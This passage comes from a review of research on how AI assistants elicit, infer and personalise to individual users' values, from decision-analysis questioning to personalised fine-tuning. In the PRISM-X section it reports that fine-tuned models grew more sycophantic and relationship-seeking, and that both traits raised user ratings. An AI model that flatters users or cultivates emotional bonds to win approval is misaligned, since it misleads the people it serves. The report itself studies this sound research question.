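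In exercises based on decision analysis, people say how much each outcome matters to them and a model calculates which option fits. These exercises did best at aligning people's choices with their values, but Witteman and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect how the trials measured success. People who have just seen which option matches their answers can easily choose it, whether or not the answers captured what they care about.

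In the trials, exercises that forced people to make trade-offs did not do significantly better than the others on either measure. In trials that compared exercises directly, people ranked the same considerations differently depending on the exercise, as one would expect if people partly construct their preferences while answering. Open discussion had weak results overall. In one trial of people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, it improved communication about future care but increased distress.

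People may also benefit from a question without noticing. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise in which people rate combinations of features and each new set depends on their earlier ratings. The exercise made people's choices fit their values better, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted. An assistant that judged its questions by whether users felt clearer afterwards might drop an exercise like this one.

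About half the trials in the 2021 review involved real decisions, but Witteman and colleagues caution that their main results depended heavily on fairly similar groups of people making hypothetical ones. Patients also usually choose from a short list of treatments with known risks. The user with the job offer has no such list and may not have thought of asking the new employer about remote work.

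### Asking what a person pays attention to

The methods so far either start from a list of values or infer them from choices. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead interview people about how they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is only a practical criterion, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

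People seldom describe their values this way when asked directly. They offer slogans, goals or rules. The interviewer, a chatbot built on GPT-4, therefore has four ways of getting further:

- It can ask what the person pays attention to when they choose by the value they named.
- If they state a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects.
- If they can't answer, it can ask about a time they lived by the value.
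- If no such time comes to mind, it can ask about someone they admire for it, and what that person would notice.

Suppose the user with the job offer says "family comes first". The assistant might ask about a past decision that the user and their partner handled well. The user remembers buying a flat, and says they kept checking whether their partner was agreeing or just giving in. The assistant learns much more from this answer than from a high score for caring. For instance, it could suggest that the user find out what their partner would say if the offer had no deadline.

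The chatbot then checks that the person values these criteria for their own sake and turns them into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The person can edit the card until they are satisfied.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The interview was about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Participants later read short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

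Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. Participants were just as likely to endorse cards written for a different request (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply beyond the situation that produced them. But the software had selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which weakens this evidence.

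The study was designed to collect values from a population for training a shared model, so it is only indirect evidence about serving one user. Participants described how an assistant should treat someone else, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a model may differ. Most of the results are participants' opinions of the process, which don't show that a card would predict its owner's choices. The film experiment is a reason not to assume that it would.

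A more basic objection is that the model shapes the wording. GPT-4 generates the next question, selects which remarks to keep and phrases the card. A participant who typed a few plain sentences gets back a polished account of their values, which they may accept because it is flattering or better expressed than their own would be. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people towards particular considerations. Letting participants edit the card gives some protection, but mainly against wording that seems wrong to them.

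Klingefjord and colleagues discuss bias in the stories their model wrote and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. The same question applies to the cards. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post announcing the study, asked whether the team had data on what happens when the process changes. Researchers could get such data by having two different models interview the same person, then checking whether the cards agree and which card better predicts the person's later choices.

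## How can an assistant choose a question and decide when to stop asking?

An assistant can usually generate far more questions than a user will answer. Someone with a job offer might answer two before getting advice, but probably not twenty. Decision theorists worked out how to choose among questions long before language models existed, and some of the early work concerned pregnancy.

### A hidden profile and costly questions

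Doctors often recommended prenatal testing to all women over 35. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but can also cause a miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman feels about each outcome. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) objected that one rule rarely suits everyone. They designed a program that asks each woman about her own utilities. It can't ask about every outcome, because their model of the decision had 108 of them.

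The program starts with a probability for each possible set of utilities, estimated from other women's answers. It finds the recommendation that is best on average given those probabilities, and estimates how much worse this is likely to be than the one that would suit the woman best. If that expected loss is small enough, it stops asking. Otherwise it asks the question whose answer should improve the recommendation most, revises the probabilities and repeats the process.

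In each question, the user chooses between one outcome for certain and a gamble between their favourite and least favourite outcomes. The user with the job offer might have to choose either the trial year for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of their favourite outcome and a 40% chance of their least favourite. If they prefer the trial year, they value it at more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 for their least favourite outcome to 1 for their favourite.

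Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. Its recommendations fell short of the best choice by an average of 0.01 to 0.04, but the largest shortfall was 0.28. A few questions were therefore enough for most women, but led to a poor recommendation for at least one. The program took its answers from the stored utilities, so the test doesn't show how reliably women would answer in person.

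Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, represented the whole exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a series of choices in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utilities, which don't change during the conversation. At each turn the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a decision, which ends the process. The user's replies are evidence about the utilities but can be wrong, with a probability of 3% in Boutilier's examples. The system tries to maximise the expected utility of its final decision minus the total penalty for its questions.

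Boutilier acknowledges in a footnote that averaging over possible users assumes that their utilities share a scale. If 0 means a dull year for one user and the end of a relationship for another, treating the two zeros as equal will understate what the second user has at stake.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in the final answer from asking a question, before subtracting the cost of asking:

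value of information = expected value of the best answer after the reply − value of the best answer now

In the college-admissions example, suppose the assistant asks each student whether they will need help with the fees, and everyone answers truthfully. The 80% with high incomes get essay tips, worth 1.0 to them, and the 20% with low incomes get grant information, worth 10. The average value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.80. Without asking, the assistant's best option is to give everyone grant information, which has an average value of 2.64. The question is therefore worth 0.16, and the assistant should ask it only if the burden of answering is smaller than that.

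Pairwise ratings, however, favour essay tips, which are worth only 1.00 on average. Asking the question would raise that average by 1.80, but giving everyone grant information without asking would raise it by 1.64. An experiment that compares asking with a poor default can therefore make questions look much more useful than they are.

An assistant that trusted the pooled scores would not ask, because according to those scores essay tips are best for everyone, so no reply could change the answer. To recognize that the question is useful, the assistant has to know that some students would value grant information far more than others do.

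Unreliable replies also reduce a question's value. Suppose 5% of the low-income students say they don't need help, perhaps out of embarrassment. The value of the question falls from 0.16 to 0.07. If 10% say so, it falls to zero, because the assistant would give the same answer whatever the student said. About 2.4% of the students who say no would then have low incomes, which is enough to make grant information the better answer for that group too (1.02 against 1.00).

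A question's value can't be negative if the assistant interprets replies correctly and then picks the best answer, because it can always ignore the replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this. When models in PrefDisco asked questions and then gave worse answers than a generic one, they were probably misusing the replies.

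### Learning about the user without improving the answer

Many systems instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty about the user. If the possible profiles have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the reply

Information gain is measured in bits, and a question that divides users into two equal groups yields one bit. Suppose half the college applicants want to study science and half want to study arts, and the three kinds of content are equally useful to both halves. Asking about their subject yields one bit, but its value of information is zero because it wouldn't change the assistant's answer. Asking about money yields only 0.72 bits, because the answer is easier to guess when users split 80–20, but its value of information is 0.16. An assistant that maximised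 information gain would therefore ask about the subject.

Information gain works better when the only task is to identify one thing. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) had GPT-4 find which of ten products a simulated shopper wanted. Each turn, GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions, and a small program picked the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. This system did better after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four. Almost anything it learned helped it rule out a product, whereas much of what an assistant could learn about someone's values is irrelevant to the advice they need today.

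Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches. In their method, REVOIR, a language model lists several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then predicts how the user would reply to a candidate question under each guess, writes the answer it would give after each reply, and scores these answers. The assistant asks the question if the improvement in score outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it. A second version works the same way but maximises information gain.

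On ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, REVOIR running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B reached its best score, 0.553 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked as many as 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540. Answering without asking any questions scored only 0.495. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is small, so REVOIR's main benefit was a shorter conversation.

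In a second test, which concerned preferences, the assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden wishes such as non-dairy milk. Given some example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these wishes. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

### Deciding when to stop

The assistant can also use the value of information to decide when to stop asking. It should answer once no available question is worth more than the trouble of asking it. The ambitious user in the swing-weighting example scored moving at 70, the trial year at 55 and staying at 50. The user who cared most about the partner's job and friends scored them at 50, 60 and 80. If the assistant thinks the two profiles are equally likely, its best advice is to stay, which scores 65 on average. A question that revealed the right profile would raise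 the average to 75, so it is worth 10 points. If the user's earlier remarks had made the assistant 95% sure of the second profile, the same question would be worth only 1 point. If the trouble of asking is equivalent to 2 points, the assistant should ask when the profiles are equally likely and give its advice when it is 95% sure.

Simpler rules set a fixed number of questions, or stop once the assistant is confident enough. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that neither rule considers the stakes. In one of their tests, a model had to guess an animal for a reward of 1 or diagnose an illness for a reward of 10, with the same penalty per question. A single confidence threshold requires the same certainty for both tasks, although it makes sense to be surer of the diagnosis.

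Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 5.01 points with the value-of-information rule when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best of the simpler rules, even after the researchers had tuned the simpler rules. When the penalty was 0.20, the value-of-information rule lost 0.96 points, while never asking would have lost none. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

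Looking only one question ahead can also make an assistant stop too early. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a ring, and the user values two neighbouring ones at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05. The seventh is worth about 0.75. The system doesn't know which two the user prefers, and it can choose either a gamble between any two neighbours or the seventh outcome for certain. One question can at best narrow the possibilities to two pairs, and the best gamble is then worth only 0.725. Since no single reply would change the decision, the system asks nothing and chooses the seventh outcome. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the right pair, and the gamble between them is worth about 0.95. Even after subtracting Boutilier's 0.02 per question, that is better than the seventh outcome.

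Sometimes it takes less effort from the user if the assistant answers first and lets them object. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed simulated users to correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. This approach suits mistakes that users can spot and undo. A user can easily ask for a shorter reply, but someone who follows bad advice about a job may not discover the mistake until after they have moved.

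People seem to follow a rough version of the same rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask for clarification of various requests. Having two possible actions instead of one raised the ratings by about 20 points. Making a mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised them by only 4 or 5 points.

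The assistant can also let the user decide when to stop. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask about details missing from a request for an image, rewarding it for each detail that reached the final description. With a patient simulated user and the same number of questions, the model recovered 28% of the missing details before training and 78% after. In a study with 76 people, who could stop answering at any time, the trained model produced closer matches to a target image with fewer questions and in less time.

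When the trained models had to decide when to stop, they stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. They had been trained to choose questions with the number fixed, so they hadn't learned when to stop. The task was also easier than asking about values, because participants could see the picture they were describing.

### How CAPE uses other people's preferences

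If preferences tend to go together, an assistant can learn about several of them from one reply. *Making Rational Decisions* allowed for this in 2000, and *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* applies the idea to assistants with a four-step method called CAPE.

1. Before meeting the user, CAPE studies complete preference profiles from other people. For each of 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, it fits a formula that predicts someone's preference from their other preferences.
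2. It asks the user about one criterion and updates its predictions for all the others.
3. It picks the next criterion according to how uncertain its prediction is, or how much a reply would reduce its uncertainty about the rest.
4. After five questions, it predicts the complete profile, including criteria it never asked about, and passes this to a language model that writes the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a scale from 1 to 5 the formula is: liking for formal definitions = 3 − 0.75 × (liking for a conversational tone − 3). A user who rates a conversational tone 1 has a predicted score of 4.5 for formal definitions, and one who rates it 5 has a predicted score of 1.5. In an example from the study with two such users, CAPE next asked the first about formal definitions and the second about humour.

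The researchers tested CAPE on problems from PrefDisco, with simulated users who each cared about only two to four criteria. On average, CAPE closed 80.8% of the gap between a generic answer and one written with the user's full profile, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions closed 68.5%. CAPE used about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language model.

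CAPE also needed fewer questions than the reinforcement-learning model, which took 2.5 times as many to match CAPE's results on mathematics and seven times as many on medicine. On social and commonsense reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's results after 15 questions were still worse than CAPE's after one. When two users gave different replies to the same question, CAPE's next question differed 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. The reinforcement-learning model's next question differed 0% to 28% of the time, and on mathematics it asked everyone the same questions.

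But an assistant that asked no questions and wrote every answer for the average profile scored 75.5% across the four subjects. CAPE's five questions added only about five points to that, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored lower. As in the college example, much of the apparent benefit of asking came from a better default.

The choice of question mattered even less. When CAPE asked about randomly chosen criteria but still used the correlations to interpret the replies, it needed six questions to do as well as it had with five. On the judge's original scale, random questions scored only 0.01 points below the best strategy in every subject. CAPE has no stopping rule, so it always asks five questions, even if the second reply has settled everything that would affect the answer.

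CAPE built profiles of preferences rather than values because its problems came from PrefDisco. The simulated users answered consistently and briefly, but the researchers note that real people's preferences may be noisy or may change. The correlations between preferences could also be misleading, because CAPE learned them from invented people, so they partly reflect which preferences a language model tends to combine.

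### Users who don't fit the pattern

Population correlations can lead an assistant to stereotype an unusual user. Someone who dislikes a conversational tone may dislike formal definitions just as much, and CAPE would give them definitions unless it happened to ask. The user can see a mistake about style and complain, but mistakes about values are harder to notice. Schwartz's theory implies that people who put achievement first tend to give less weight to caring. If the user with the job offer says that their career matters a lot, an assistant that relied on this pattern might assume that their partner matters less and recommend moving. If the user cares intensely about both, this advice would not suit them, and they would not know why the assistant gave it.

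Using the value of information to decide whether to ask gives such users some protection. Suppose the college assistant serves a school where only 2% of applicants have low incomes. Essay tips are now the best single answer, at 1.00 against 0.98 for grant information. The assistant is 98% sure that any given student has a high income, so a rule that stops at 95% confidence would skip the question about money. But the question is worth 0.02 × 9, or 0.18, which is slightly more than in the original population, because the few students who need a grant would lose so much by getting essay tips instead.

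This protection depends on the assistant giving such students a realistic probability. If the profiles it learned from included almost none of them, and it put the chance of a low income at 0.1%, it would estimate the question's value at only 0.009. It would then rarely ask, and would keep giving essay tips to the students who most needed other help.

An assistant can also choose questions without estimating how common each kind of user is. Wang and Boutilier choose questions to reduce minimax regret, the smallest worst-case loss that any available decision can guarantee given the replies so far. The worst-case loss to a student is 9 for essay tips and 0.2 for grant information, so an assistant following this rule would give grant information at any school until it knew more. But guarding against rare cases can mean worse answers or more questions for everyone else.

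*Cold-Start Personalization* recommends telling users when an answer rests on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inference. For example, the assistant might say it is assuming that the user puts their career ahead of staying in the same city as their partner, and ask whether that is right. Wojtowicz and colleagues did much the same with their participants.

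## Can an assistant learn a user's values without asking?

An assistant that tells a user what it assumes about them needs some basis for the assumption. Besides asking questions, it can use the user's ratings of earlier answers or what they have said in earlier conversations. With either source, users don't have to describe their own values, which many people find hard.

### Giving each user their own scores

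Pooled training gives an answer the same score for everyone. To make the score depend on the user, a developer can split it into parts and let each user weight the parts differently. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write it as:

score for a user = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f, called a reward feature, measures some quality of the answer, and each weight w is how much this user likes or dislikes that quality. Decision analysts use a similar formula, but they choose the qualities themselves. Here the developer trains a reward model on choices labelled with anonymous rater identifiers, and training finds both the features and each rater's weights.

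Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces two features. One happens to track how far an answer favours a career, and the other how far it protects a relationship. The trial year scores 2 on career and 1 on relationship, and the negotiated rise scores 1 and 2. For a user who weights career at 1 and relationship at 0.2, the trial year scores 2.2 overall and the rise 1.4, so Bradley and Terry's formula gives a 69% chance that this user will choose the trial year. For a user with the opposite weights, the chance is 31%.

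When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the features fixed and looks for the weights that make the user's own choices most probable. There are few weights, so a few choices can be enough. Barreto and colleagues tried between 10 and 90 choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but also selects which pairs of answers to show, favouring those the model is least certain about. In tests with simulated users, 15 pairs selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

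In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues replace the fitting step with a second network, an encoder. The encoder takes a handful of one person's choices and produces a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the person, with a margin of uncertainty. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input.

A user's choices reveal only the differences between scores, so two users' scores can end up on very different scales. This makes it harder to train one assistant for both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each user's scores with what are effectively Borda counts for that user.

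*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes personalised DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. The method learns a vector for each rater and places it before the prompt, like a few extra words. Training uses each comparison twice, once with the rater's own vector and once with a generic vector that all raters share.

| Method | What it learns about each person | What happens with a new user |
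|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Weights on shared features | The developer fits new weights to the user's first choices |
| Variational preference learning | A vector with a margin of uncertainty | The encoder produces a vector from about two to eight choices |
| Personalised DPO | A vector placed in front of the prompt | The user gets the generic vector, plus any text about them |

Personalised DPO is the least suited of the three to new users, because it has no quick way to turn their first ratings into a vector. The other two perform similarly. On a test with four simulated raters, Barreto and colleagues got 61.6% accuracy with weighted reward features, and Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.5% with the other approach. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, the two approaches did about equally well after five choices. After twenty, 85% of the answers personalised with weighted features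 beat a generic answer, compared with 80% for the other approach.

These tests favour personalisation. Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all their simulated users agreed. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues kept only the comparisons with substantial disagreement, discarding about 60% of the data.

A vector learned from a user's ratings also extends the pattern in them without capturing the reason for it. Li and colleagues simulated ten raters of summaries, seven who always preferred the longer one and three who always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. An empty summary is correct for the problem as the researchers posed it, because a rater who always prefers the shorter text should like it best. But a real person who picks short summaries presumably wants to save time and still learn what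 happened.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 real people. Each person made 15 choices, which the system used to estimate their weights, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. Participants chose the personalised version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare their method with a model trained on everyone's choices together, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that nearly everybody likes. The features were also mostly about style, such as formal against informal or concise against elaborate.

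### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

The missing comparison is the centre of Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In September 2025, they brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer released it
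- the same model after further training (fine-tuning) with DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings
- the same model fine-tuned with personalised DPO, using the vector learned from that person's own ratings
- a generic model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose prompt contained a description of the person

In the last case, the description was either a few demographic facts or those facts plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's PRISM survey, conversations and ratings.

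Each participant had four rounds of conversation, three on the same kinds of topic as in PRISM and a fourth on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated the conversations.

| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model (100-point scale) |
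|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

If people had chosen among the four models at random, they would have picked each one 25% of the time. The shares imply that, when people chose one of the two fine-tuned models, they picked the personalised one about 53% of the time. This difference was on the edge of statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when people ranked the models after the full conversation. People did rate the personalised model 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Pooled training supplied about three-quarters of the improvement over the generic model. People said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised model, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, than for the generic model.

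Fine-tuning helped equally whether people discussed their values or talked about anything they liked. It also helped with emotional wellbeing, the one topic missing from the training data.

Describing the user in the prompt did worse than not personalising at all. Demographic facts seem to have been the main problem, since conversations based on them averaged 52 out of 100, compared with 59 for the longer profile and 65 for personalised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. Commercial assistants personalise mainly by adding stored information to the prompt, and they may do this much better.

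### What fine-tuning changed in the answers

People preferred some replies partly because they were longer. First replies averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the models given a user description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage over the generic model. The personalised model had a 46% advantage, and it remained ahead of the generic model when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Most of the penalty for describing the user in the prompt seems to have come from short replies.

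The researchers also had GPT-5.4 grade the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the other two models, the fine-tuned ones scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means presenting themselves as a friend and trying to build an emotional bond. They scored 0.46 higher on specificity, which means giving concrete content that suited the request.

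All three traits were associated with higher ratings, even among replies of equal length. A one-point increase in specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the fine-tuned models suggests that greater specificity added about 2.2 points to their ratings, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together added about 1.8. These are correlations, so they give only a rough idea of what caused the higher ratings. They also combine the two fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether individual training produces more flattery than pooled training.

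### Why individual training added so little

The individual ratings were two years old, and the share of raters who used language models daily had risen from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Yet 92% of the raters agreed that the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected what they wanted. People can endorse a general description and still judge particular answers differently, but the age of the ratings is unlikely to explain most of the result.

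A model with 8 billion parameters may also be too small to adjust its answers in subtle ways. An even smaller model in Li and colleagues' summary experiment learned opposite habits for different raters, but those habits concerned length, which is about the simplest difference there is. A small model may be able to write a shorter reply for one person but not to give advice that reflects another's loyalty to a partner.

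The data are a more likely weakness. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same answers. When someone prefers a warm reply about a bereavement, it is hard to tell whether they like warmth in general or whether anyone would have wanted it there. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with PRISM suggested that the candidate answers were also too alike for ratings to reveal much about values, whatever the training method.

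Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised. People who ask about similar things may want similar answers, so a model can learn to answer questions about prayer differently from questions about tax without knowing who is asking. A participant who returned to the same topics in the same style would then benefit from their own earlier ratings through the pooled model.

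Finally, people may want similar things. Barreto and colleagues compare the best single answer for everyone with the best answer for each person. The gap between the two is the most personalisation can gain. Suppose 70% of people lean towards one answer and 30% towards another. If everyone always chose the answer they lean towards, a single answer would satisfy 70% and personalised answers 100%. If people chose it only 80% of the time, the figures would be 62% and 80%, so the possible gain would fall from 30 points to 18. If 95% of people leaned the same way, the gain would be at most 5 points.

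Barreto and colleagues simulated three new users. Two of them shared the majority's opinion on about 70% of the test comparisons, and adapting the reward model to them made little difference. The third had more unusual tastes and clearly benefited.

PRISM-X can't separate these explanations, but similarity between people seems insufficient on its own. In the original PRISM study, most participants preferred some other model to the overall favourite. Thin and uniform data would hide real differences between people, and most of the preferences it did contain, such as for longer and more specific replies, were shared by nearly everyone. Having participants also talk to a model using another person's vector could have shown whether even the 1.5-point advantage depended on the individual's own data.

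### How well do simulated users stand in for real ones?

Personalised DPO had looked more promising before real people tried it. When Li and colleagues tested it on PRISM with GPT-4o playing the participants, it beat or tied with ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. Counting ties as wins inflates these figures, and with so few cases the margin of error is about 11 points. The two studies also trained their models somewhat differently. But in another test on PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues' model judge chose replies that followed a participant's written instructions over generic ones 62% of the time, whereas the real participants in PRISM-X disliked the models with descriptions in their prompts.

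Kirk and colleagues tested simulation by repeating their whole experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their wishes for how an AI should behave. GPT-4o ranked the person's four actual conversations in one version, and in the other it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

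| Who chose | How often the choice matched the person's top-ranked model |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated user, after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The same person, according to their ratings | 69% |

The last row compares each person's ratings with their own ranking of the same conversations, which gives an idea of how well any prediction could do. Averaged over all participants, the simulated users came close to the real order of the four models. The version that read the real conversations made one error. It ranked pooled above personalised fine-tuning, reversing the comparison that the experiment was about.

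The simulated users behaved differently from real people. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in first position best 45% of the time and the one in last position best 7% of the time, although the order was random. Humans did so 24% and 29% of the time. Simulated users preferred safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users also flattered the assistant far more (3.4 out of 10, compared with 1.2) and volunteered more about their own values and experiences (3.9, compared with 2.5).

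In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to produce a more sycophantic reply from the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became slightly less so. A developer who tested only with simulated users might therefore miss conversations in which the assistant and a real person increasingly agree with each other.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues gave it only a written profile. Researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate users, and these may do better. Still, many of the experiments on asking questions relied on similar simulations. Such tests can probably identify a method that is much better on average, but they are weak evidence that an assistant has understood a particular person. They may also overstate how well questions work, because simulated users reveal more about themselves than people do.

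### What people think of being profiled

After the experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about six ways for an assistant to learn about them. Methods in which people deliberately supply information averaged 74 on a 100-point scale that combined usefulness, comfort and control, while methods that infer it averaged 53. People were happiest to state their preferences or rate answers, and least happy for an assistant to use their psychological characteristics or physical reactions. Learning from past chats ranked in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. These participants had twice volunteered to rate answers for research, so they may mind rating less than most people do.

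### Predicting a value profile from a month of chat

A rating shows that someone liked an answer, while a conversation may contain their reasons, worries and plans. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a model could work out a person's values from such conversations.

Twenty people aged 20 to 29, from a range of cultures, chatted with a bot called Day for about a month. They were recruited through personal and professional contacts. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with a prompt that instructed it to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. On average, people sent it 159 messages over 8.5 sessions, about their jobs, hobbies, families and anxieties. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

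The model gave the person's exact answer 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time, and a model could do better than that by learning only which values most people rate highly. The overall correlation of 0.58 between the model's value scores and people's own has the same limitation, since someone who knew only that people usually rate caring above power could also get a positive correlation.

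Yun and colleagues report a more demanding measure for each value, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa in which large errors count more than small ones. As before, 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Here are seven of the 19 values:

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Caring for those close to one | 76% | 0.33 |
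| Being dependable | 79% | 0.24 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Self-direction in thought | 75% | 0.01 |

The last row shows how the two measures can diverge. If nearly everyone says that thinking for themselves matters to them, a model that always guesses a high number will usually be close, but it will have learned nothing about how people differ. Across all 19 values, the median kappa was 0.26. (The published percentages fit 21 people rather than 20, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion.)

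The model would have had some success judging how much the user with the job offer values achievement, less success with dependability, and little with tradition or wealth. An error in any of these could change the advice.

### Where the inferences went wrong

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it inherited this tendency from its training data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean towards self-expression and away from tradition in models' ordinary answers.

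The model also treated values as unimportant when participants hadn't discussed them. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country a 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature a 6, and the model again gave it a 2, although he thought his remarks about meditation should have been a clue. People often don't discuss what they take for granted. A user in a happy relationship might spend a month complaining about work and hardly mention their partner, and an assistant that made the same mistake would infer that the partner matters little to them.

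In other cases the model read too much into a detail. It cited one participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy, though he had rated wealth 5 out of 6. It also confused related ideas. When a woman wrote "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist", the model inferred that avoiding public shame was extremely important to her, but she rated it 3 and said she didn't much care what others thought.

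The model sometimes inferred a value correctly without any direct evidence. One man rated national security 5, and the model gave the same rating based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans to study law. The questionnaire is an imperfect standard, because a few participants found they had misread items, and one thought that Koreans like her tended to choose answers near the middle.

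### Feeling understood and being understood

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but people could hold that general opinion without thinking the model had got their own values right. In a more direct test, participants saw two charts, one drawn from their own questionnaire and the other from the model's predictions, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better.

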